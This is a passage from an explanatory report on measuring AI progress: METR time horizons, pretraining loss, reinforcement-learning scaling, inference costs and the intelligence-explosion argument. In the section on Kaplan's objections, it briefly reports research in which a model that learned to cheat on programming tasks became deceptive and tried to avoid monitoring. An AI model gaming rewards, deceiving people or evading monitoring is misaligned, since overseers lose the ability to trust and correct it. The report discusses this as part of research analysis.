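A computer can check nearly all the tasks behind these figures, as with the maths and programming tests in the ECI. Progress on them may therefore be weak evidence of progress on work where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. For this reason, METR included tasks that require judgement.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had used a similar task before, in its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5, which included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026).

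Models are nonetheless getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful.

These results strongly suggest a gap between AI's performance on checkable work and on judgement, but they give little indication of whether the gap is growing. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no unit, so nobody can convert it into a doubling time to compare with 3.6 months. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

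### Could growth become faster than exponential?

There is an argument that the time horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. An AI system at least as good as people at every kind of work could finish any project that people can, however long, so its time horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such a system arrives on any particular date, growth must be faster than exponential before then. METR (2026) calls this a good argument in a January note on the limitations of time horizons.

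The usual explanation for why doublings would get faster is that skill at long tasks carries over to longer ones. To go from a one-minute task to a one-hour task, a model has to learn to plan, keep track of its work and recover from mistakes. Someone who can already do that for a year can probably do it for two. Each doubling would then require less new skill than the last, so if the underlying skills improved steadily, each doubling would also take less time.

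There is some evidence that models have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues found that in 12 of 31 failed runs, a version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. The same thing happened in only 2 of 32 failed runs by o1. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failed runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison is imperfect because o1's failures were on harder tasks.

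People also fail at long tasks. In the original study, only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Suppose people succeed at 90% of one-hour tasks and 50% of 30-hour tasks, while a model succeeds at 85% and 45%. The model's 50% horizon is below 30 hours, yet it is almost as good as people at both lengths. If a small improvement lets it match people at every length, its horizon relative to theirs becomes infinite. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* therefore argues that measuring horizons at a fixed success rate probably understates progress towards human-level performance. It estimates that models will reach that level between early and late 2026, depending on the strength of the human baseline. Paid contractors who have never seen a project before are a weak baseline for long work, which makes the estimate less reliable.

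The careers of engineers suggest that skill at short tasks doesn't carry over easily to longer ones. An engineer who has mastered week-long tasks takes years to become able to run year-long projects, and many never do. Suppose a company trusts a new engineer with one-day tasks and, eight years later, with a year-long project. A year has about 250 working days, so the length of task the engineer can handle has doubled about eight times in eight years. That is ordinary exponential growth, and nothing in the example suggests that the later doublings come faster than the earlier ones.

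A possible reply is that people learn slowly from long projects because they get so few results. Someone who runs year-long projects gets one result a year, whereas a developer can have thousands of copies of a model attempt a task at once. But even with thousands of copies, a year-long task is slow to learn from. The underlying disagreement is about whether long projects mostly need more of the same skills, such as persistence and error correction, or new ones, such as deciding what is worth building and working with other people. METR's tasks can't settle this because they are self-contained and don't require collaboration.

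The trend can't settle the question yet either. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, while Epoch AI's later tests could not distinguish between several upward-bending curves. As with the ECI, curves that barely differ now can diverge enormously later. If the horizon's next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. If each takes only 5% less time, they need 80 months. But the first three doublings would take 10.8 months in the first case and 11.4 in the second, a difference of less than three weeks. In its note, METR makes the same point about a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which is highly sensitive to exactly how growth speeds up, even though there is little data on that.

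### Criticisms of the method

Transformer published its critique, *Against the METR graph*, partly because the chart is influential. People repost the chart, often suggesting that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Critics of the method object mainly to the tasks, the mix of tasks in the suite, and the people METR timed.

The tasks are tidier than real work. To test whether this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. This is decent evidence about how fast models are improving, but poor evidence about how long a real task they can finish. METR reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result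 instead of running automatic checks. Kwa and colleagues also say that they can't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the full range of tasks in a software engineer's job. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, contrasts extrapolated horizons with much shorter ones from inside OpenAI and Google.

METR accepts that its choice of people probably led it to overestimate how long experts need, which lengthens every model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a timing error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also uses only successful attempts, and accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

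That is reassuring about the pace, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR timed stronger people on its harder tasks, which would make progress look too slow. For example, the one-hour tasks might be timed correctly, while the tasks recorded as eight hours would have taken the usual people sixteen. A model that went from one hour to eight on METR's chart would then have made four doublings, not three, and the true doubling time would be a quarter shorter than the published one. The opposite bias would make progress look too fast, and may have done so when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified. They found a doubling time of about 70 days, against 143 for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suggest that the benchmark's time estimates assume someone who knows the code well, and so understate how long a contractor would need, especially for the easier tasks.

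The mix of tasks is the most serious of the three problems for measuring acceleration, because it affects the trend as well as the level. In the January revision, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. METR attributes most of these shifts to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It acknowledges that it chose the tasks without rigid selection criteria, so the new ones probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty. There are also few tasks of some lengths. *How to game the METR plot* counts only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them in cybersecurity, so a developer that trained its models heavily on cybersecurity could gain a lot on the chart without improving much elsewhere.

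The logistic formula only partly explains the exponential trend, although the same post argues that the trend follows from it almost automatically. If tasks are spread evenly over the logarithm of their length, the formula turns a steady rise in the number of tasks solved into exponential growth in hours. But each model's curve is fitted without reference to its release date, so the formula does not cause the number of tasks solved to rise steadily over time, or to rise faster after 2024.

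## How well models predict text

Pretraining loss can be measured with any text that the model did not see in training. Benchmarks and time horizons instead require tasks that models can't yet do, and these keep running out as frontier models improve. By pretraining loss, OpenAI's models have improved several times faster in 2026 than before, a larger speedup than the ECI or time horizons show.

### Loss and perplexity

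In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It gives every possible token a probability. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e^loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token, and a model that has read "I" gives the next three words these invented probabilities.

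| Next token | Probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| like | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| chocolate | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The loss is 2.30 / 3, or 0.77, and the perplexity is 2.15. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. A perplexity of 2.15 is loosely like choosing between two equally likely tokens each time, though Raschka warns against taking this literally, because some tokens are nearly certain while others have many plausible alternatives.

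Prediction is also a form of compression. An ideal code uses fewer bits for likely tokens than for unlikely ones, so a better predictor can compress the same text into less space. Pachocki argues that modern AI mostly uses the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor on a very large amount of data.

### Why loss should fall more and more slowly

Researchers have found that loss follows a fairly regular scaling law:

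loss = E + A / C^α

Here C is training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from past training runs. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. For example, E could be 0.6, A 0.4 and α 0.15, with C measured as a multiple of the first model's training compute.

| Compute | A / C^α | Loss | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | – |
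| 100 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

If compute grows tenfold every year, loss falls half as much in each two-year period as in the one before. Better methods act like extra compute, so the same holds for effective compute, which counts both. Under this law, even a constant yearly drop in loss requires effective compute to grow by a larger factor each year.

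### OpenAI's record

OpenAI has privately tracked its models' loss since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). In November 2026 Pachocki published the figures for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. The models were tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. Each score is for the base model, before any reinforcement learning.

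GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. Models began to solve open maths problems once the loss had fallen to about 0.76. This drop means that the typical probability (the geometric mean) models assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

Improvement between those points was uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2, and an internal model's loss is lower still.

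Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to this record for METR, leaving out the internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on the method, and a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times. Even a fourfold speedup would be large, but the second line covers only nine months.

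### Speeding up or catching up

The scaling law makes a lasting sevenfold speedup hard to believe. It implies that the rate at which loss falls is proportional to both the growth rate of effective compute and the remaining distance to E, which shrinks as loss falls. For loss to fall seven times faster, a developer whose effective compute used to double once a year would have to double it more than seven times a year, which is more than 128-fold annual growth.

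It is more plausible that the earlier pace was abnormally slow. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute in quick succession. gw calls this the null hypothesis and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out.

Some rough arithmetic supports gw. With the invented constants above, a developer that starts at a loss of 0.90 and multiplies its effective compute by twelve in a year should see its loss fall by about 0.09. With a much less favourable α of 0.05, the loss should still fall by about 0.035. OpenAI's drop of 0.022 is smaller than both.

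The choice of models matters too. GPT-4.5 reached a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same more than a year later. A line from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 falls by roughly 0.05 a year, and a line from GPT-4.5 to 0.76 in late 2026 falls by roughly 0.07. GPT-4.5 was unusually large for its time, so these three points are hardly a neutral selection, but they show how much of the sevenfold figure comes from the smaller models in between.

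Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to METR, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. So catching up probably explains much of the break in OpenAI's trend, though perhaps not all of it. Faster research with the help of AI could explain some of the rest.

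Part of the break might also be an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits the sample of test code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that it explains the curve.

The way models divide text into tokens may distort the comparison. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 120 on the same file. If one divides the file into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, although they predict the file equally well. That difference is almost as large as the whole improvement in OpenAI's record. OpenAI changed its token vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The newer vocabulary is about twice as large, which tends to produce fewer tokens and a higher loss per token. An uncorrected chart would therefore understate progress in 2024 and exaggerate the later break, but the vocabulary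 change alone could not make loss fall in 2026.

Training data is harder to correct for. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They compared the models on easy benchmark questions because loss on a fixed text is not a fair comparison between models trained on different data. OpenAI's record has the same weakness. If its newer models were trained on more code that resembles the company's own, the drop in their loss on the company's code would overstate their gain in general ability.

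### Advantages over benchmarks

Even so, loss avoids several problems of the other measures. Models too weak to solve a single FrontierMath problem still differ in their loss. Strong models never reach a perfect score, because loss falls ever more slowly towards a floor. Nobody has to write hard questions, time human experts or set a pass mark. Keeping the test text private also makes it less likely that a model has already seen it.

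Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to predict how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Comparisons between companies are much weaker. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The companies also test on different code. Each company's record can therefore show whether that company has sped up, but not which company is ahead.

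### Kaplan's objections

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor AI. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with three objections. The first is that loss misses much of what makes models capable, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists the figures. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal index.

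| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Like GPT-4o and o3, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but different scores (130, 133 and 140). Ranking models by loss can even put them in the wrong order. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

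The second objection is that developers could easily game a limit. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) relays Kaplan's argument that a company could, at almost no cost, adjust its training to make the measured loss look worse without weakening the model.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning takes place in practice environments, and a flawed environment can reward cheating. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, and 凤凰网 reports Anthropic's evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. The Chinese commentary *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) cites earlier Anthropic research in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became deceptive and tried to avoid monitoring.

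The last two objections concern what companies would do under a limit, so they do little to discredit data from before any limit existed. Gaming would also make loss look worse, but OpenAI's loss has improved. The first objection matters for judging acceleration. If loss did not capture the large gains of 2024 and 2025, a later break in the loss trend might reflect a change in the source of progress rather than its speed.

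Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress loss fails to capture in reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models whose base versions had equal perplexity, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. The result was similar for perplexity on code and on web text. Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading companies, but if it does, progress would at most halve in pace if loss stopped improving.

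### What a fall in loss implies

When a model's loss on a fixed text falls and the test is otherwise unchanged, the model has become better at predicting text of that kind. This usually makes it a better starting point for later training. Raschka says that pretraining supplies the knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. He is also fascinated by how well loss still tracks performance in practice.

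The size of a drop in loss is a poor guide to what a model can newly do, because loss is an average over every token. Suppose a 1,000-token proof depends on a single token, and a new model raises that token's probability from 0.1% to 50%. Loss on the proof falls by only 0.006. If the new model instead raises the probability of 100 routine tokens from 80% to 99%, loss falls by 0.021, more than three times as much, but the model is no closer to finding the proof.

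There is also no established way to predict a model's abilities from its loss. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

Techkoll reports that METR looked for a matching break in 2026 in two capability measures, the ECI and METR's own index, and found none. In a note of December 5, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in that respect while their loss was flat, and then mainly in their base models. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

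The hypothesis fits Kaplan's figures well. It would mean that capability has kept rising at about its 2024 pace, with better pretraining now producing some of the gains that previously came from reinforcement learning. If both now improved quickly, the capability indices should start to rise faster.

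## One-time gains and lasting increases in pace

The faster pace that began in 2024 will last only if its causes do. Some of the likely causes are temporary. For instance, a developer can shift spending from one kind of training to another, but only until the new kind takes up most of the budget. Other causes, such as a growing supply of chips or a steady flow of better methods, could continue for years.

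A one-time gain and a lasting increase in pace look identical in the scores at first. On Epoch AI's index, the record rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 points a year with them. Suppose the extra 8 points a year come from one new source that runs out after three years. Progress then drops back to 6 points a year, but the record stays 24 points higher than it would otherwise have been, which equals four years of progress at the old pace. During those three years, the scores would be the same if the source were permanent, so telling the two apart sooner requires looking at the causes.

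### Reinforcement learning catches up

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* set out the main argument for a one-time gain. OpenAI appears to have used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, which it had released four months earlier. Total training compute at the frontier was growing about fourfold a year. Reinforcement learning compute is part of that total, so it can't keep growing faster than the total for long.

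Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a developer's training compute and grows tenfold every four months, while the total grows fourfold a year.

| Month | Total training compute | Reinforcement learning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 159 | 10 | 6% |
| 8 | 252 | 100 | 40% |
| 10 | 317 | 316 | Almost 100% |

From month ten at the latest, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. In practice the limit comes earlier, because pretraining needs compute too. On maths and coding tests, performance seems to rise roughly with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute, so each tenfold increase gives about the same gain. The developer in the example goes from three tenfold increases a year to 0.6. If nothing else changed, the yearly gain from scaling up reinforcement learning would fall by 80%.

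Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real starting share of reinforcement learning compute for o1 or o3. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% as much compute on reinforcement learning for its R1 model as on pretraining the base model. Nvidia used under 1% for Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Epoch AI expected the catch-up to be complete by 2026 if reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months.

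Ord is more pessimistic in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimating that developers must increase this compute 10,000-fold to get the same gain as from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, gives an intuitive reason for the inefficiency. A model may reason for hundreds of pages about a problem and then learn only whether its final answer was right, not which step went wrong.

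The 10,000-fold figure is weakly supported, though. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) traces it to two OpenAI charts with no numbers on their compute axes. In those charts, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised o1's score on a maths contest from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times more inference raised it from about 20% to 80%. Epoch AI also cites smaller-scale research in which one training algorithm gained more than twice as much as another from the same increase in compute. This matters for the catch-up argument because that argument gives a reason for compute growth to slow, but no limit on how much developers can learn to get out of the compute they have.

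### Paying for longer answers

Reasoning models also cost more to run because their answers are longer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to measure how much of their advantage comes from this extra length. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the earlier Claude model from which Anthropic probably trained it, and attributed any gain at equal answer length to better training and the rest to longer reasoning, which was up to 30 times as long.

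| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the split is a little artificial, since training taught the model to make good use of the extra length. But the difference matters for cost, because a developer pays for training once and for long answers every time someone asks a question. Wiblin points out that going from almost no thinking time to a minute was affordable, but there aren't enough chips in the world to extend that to 10 or 100 minutes for ordinary questions.

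In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* extended the argument to METR's time horizons. Ord divided what it costs a model to reach its 50% horizon by the length of that horizon to get an hourly rate to compare with a human engineer's $120. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of about an hour and a half. Among the few models on METR's chart, those with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates, so Ord concluded that unsustainable spending was driving part of the trend. Ord warned that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, and that the true costs might be several times lower.

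Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that people also cost more for bigger jobs. Suppose a model does a one-hour task for $4 when a person would charge $120, and its successor does an eight-hour task for $32 when a person would charge $960. The bill is eight times larger, but the model still costs about 3% as much as the person. Developers can keep increasing spending in this way indefinitely, and they approach a limit only if the model's cost rises as a fraction of the human cost.

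In *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting*, Redwood Research used METR's data to check whether rising costs explained the gains. Models completed tasks near their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of the human cost, with no upward trend from older models to newer ones. When the analysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price, the horizon still doubled about every three months, almost as fast as with no cap.

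The two analyses give very different costs for the same models. Redwood Research found that GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, whereas under Ord's method the model needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. The horizon comes from a fitted curve, so successes on four-hour tasks help raise it. Ord in effect divided the cost of those longer tasks by the shorter horizon. Redwood Research's figure is also biased, because the tasks a model succeeds at may be the cheaper ones. Including failures raised the costs of o1 and o3 but did not create an upward trend.

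Redwood Research has the stronger argument on time horizons. Ord's first result is harder to dismiss, because an exam question doesn't become a larger task when a model spends 30 times as long on it. Some of the jump in exam scores when reasoning models arrived was probably a one-time gain from spending longer on each question.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, so the cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI cautions that small, cheap models may do better on benchmarks than in real use, which would exaggerate the trend.

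### The dispute over Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, the new model was about six months of progress ahead of the old one. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers four explanations:

- a fluke, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals
- an unusually large training run
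- general skills at long tasks, which would make further progress easier
- AI tools that had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive

Only the last two would sustain the faster pace, and Todd finds the first two more plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it is about five times the size. If its training compute also rose fivefold, that single increase equalled about fourteen months of normal growth, and Anthropic could not repeat it two months later.

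Todd proposed checking Mythos's time horizon, which the in-house scores suggested should be around 40 hours. METR's tasks turned out to be too short to confirm this. Another of Todd's tests was whether the next one or two big releases would also beat the ECI trend. They barely did. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra each landed less than a point above Epoch AI's line, so whatever happened at Anthropic did not bend the record for the whole industry. (Todd also cites an outside estimate that put Mythos itself on the public trend, but a reader replied that the estimate was a conversion of Anthropic's own scores, so it hardly counts as a second measurement.)

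METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier pace. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this. One oversized training run is therefore unlikely to explain the whole speed-up, though it may explain part of it. dprkay redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if the line after it is also 1.63 times as steep as the line before.

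In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic reading. OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, but neither company's has doubled twice. Anthropic may simply have got the speed-up from reasoning a year later than OpenAI. I would not put too much weight on the dates, since each company has few models to plot, but this reading does explain why the industry's record shows only one acceleration. METR instead attributes most of Anthropic's current speed-up to AI help with research.

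### Growth in compute and methods

Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ enormously, mostly because they count different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits changes to the core learning algorithm with perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, on top of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. That is only about 33% a year over eight years, but it leaves out several other kinds of improvement. At the other extreme, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates how quickly developers cut the compute needed to match an existing capability. Its median estimate is 16 times a year and its headline figure is 60, although a rerun without some questionable models brought the average down to 44.

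The last column here multiplies each estimate by fourfold growth in training compute.

| What the estimate counts | Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithms only | 1.3 times | 5 times |
| Data and recipes, in Patel and Han's small models | 1.9 times | 8 times |
| Cost of developing a model, from Epoch AI | 3 times | 12 times |
| Catching up, median | 16 times | 64 times |
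| Catching up, headline figure | 60 times | 240 times |

The catch-up figures probably overstate progress at the frontier, because followers can train small models on reasoning that a stronger model has written out, while the leading company has no stronger model to copy. Even a 60-fold gain every year would be a steady pace on a logarithmic scale. The estimates are also averages over several years, so they can't show whether methods have started to improve faster.

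Reasoning is one of the better methods. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's lead over GPT-4o to a major algorithmic innovation rather than to much more training compute. Each such discovery gives a one-time gain, but developers keep making new ones. Wiblin describes how companies scaled up next-word prediction, then training on human feedback, then reasoning, moving to the next method each time returns began to shrink. Better pretraining at OpenAI may be the latest example.

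If discoveries that each bring a one-time gain keep coming at the same rate, progress is steady. A lasting increase in pace would require discoveries to come more often or bring larger gains.

### The slowdown that forecasters expected

In January 2026 Wiblin summarised why many analysts expected slower progress in 2026 and 2027. Longer answers were getting too expensive, and the world did not have the chips to scale up reinforcement learning another thousandfold. The *METR Time Horizons* post made a similar forecast at about the same time. Wiblin was not confident in the reasoning, because companies had always found something else to scale.

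The slowdown hasn't happened so far. At the old pace, the ECI record would have risen from 155 in December 2025 to about 160 by September 2026. It reached 166, in line with the faster trend. METR's time horizons have also kept doubling at close to the faster rate.

That rules out a return to the old pace early in 2026, but the forecasts run to the end of 2027. The analysts may also have been right that growth in reinforcement learning would slow during 2026, but wrong that overall progress would slow with it. Better pretraining could have made up the difference, as METR's hypothesis about OpenAI's models would imply. Outsiders can't check, because the leading companies disclose little about how they divide their training compute.

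### Observations that would separate the two

That division is the most useful missing number. If a company's models kept improving at the same pace for a year or two after reinforcement learning's share of its compute stopped growing, the catch-up could not have sustained that pace. Without the number, it helps to follow each company separately. OpenAI scaled up reasoning first, so if the gains from reasoning run out, OpenAI's progress should slow before Anthropic's.

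Researchers can already use METR's data to test whether progress depends on rising inference costs, and they could apply Redwood Research's spending caps to every new model. The time horizon with spending capped at 1/32 of what a human would cost has kept up with the uncapped one. If it began to fall behind, more of the progress would be coming from longer and more expensive runs.

Testing whether Mythos's large training run was the main cause of the faster pace requires comparing models of similar size. If a successor trained with similar compute still improved at the same pace, it would be strong evidence against this explanation.

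The contribution of better methods is the hardest to isolate at the frontier, where compute, data and algorithms all change together. Patel and Han avoid this problem by training small models on a fixed budget. Repeating their experiment every year with the latest data and training recipes would show whether the yearly efficiency gain is growing, at least for methods that work at small scale.

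## The argument that AI progress compounds

AI help with research could compound in a way that a growing budget for reinforcement learning does not, because better AI should be better at building its successor.

The British mathematician I. J. Good first made this argument in 1965. He reasoned that since designing machines is intellectual work, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" (quoted in Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Those machines could design better ones still, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson described a version that requires only better software on the chips a company already has.

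The argument has five premises:

1. AI can do a growing share of AI research.
2. More research effort produces faster algorithmic progress.
3. Each gain makes it easier to automate the next one.
4. Ideas don't get harder to find so fast that they cancel out the extra effort.
5. No other input, such as compute, data or time, holds progress back.

If the first three are true and the fourth is false, AI gives research a one-time push that fades. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, assess the evidence for the whole chain and find it preliminary and sometimes mixed, but consistent with an explosion. (Eth and Davidson are among the authors.)

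### A growth equation

Economists often model innovation with this equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, such as how much work a model does per unit of compute, and E is research effort. λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives A's growth rate, E^λ / A^β.

Now suppose AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed. If a model comes to need half as much compute, the company can run twice as many copies, so E is proportional to A. The equation becomes

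growth rate = c · A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Chan and colleagues define the returns to research effort as r = λ/β. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and if r is below 1, it falls.

Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. The company then has twice as many AI researchers, which by itself would double the pace of progress, but ideas are also harder to find by a factor of 2^β. If β is 0.5, that factor is about 1.41, so progress is 2/1.41, or about 1.41, times as fast, and the next doubling takes about 8.5 months. If β is 2, the factor is 4, so the pace halves and the next doubling takes 24 months.

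| r | β | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

The three doublings take a little over two years in the top row and seven years in the bottom row, where progress keeps slowing but never quite stops. In the top row, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months, so the curve diverges at a finite date. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that physical limits must bring r below 1 at some point, so the practical question is how far A could rise first.

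(Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent of A in the equation for dA/dt, which is 1 + λ − β. It is a different number with the same threshold of 1.)

### Ideas get harder to find

The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors published the standard evidence for diminishing returns in 2020. As Chan and colleagues summarize it, fields as different as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed substantially more research labor to sustain the same rate of progress. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, among the critics who think diminishing returns or more fundamental limits will prevent an intelligence explosion.

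The argument can still hold even if new ideas get harder to find. A more efficient model lets a company run more automated researchers at once, whereas a discovery in agriculture doesn't create more agricultural scientists. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by the same factor.

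The dispute is therefore about the size of r, and past growth gives some indication of it. In the equation, when progress is steady, A grows r times as fast as research effort. If the number of researchers in a field doubled every three years while its efficiency doubled every two, r would be 1.5.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates that Ho and Whitfill made in 2025 for three subfields of AI research. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1.

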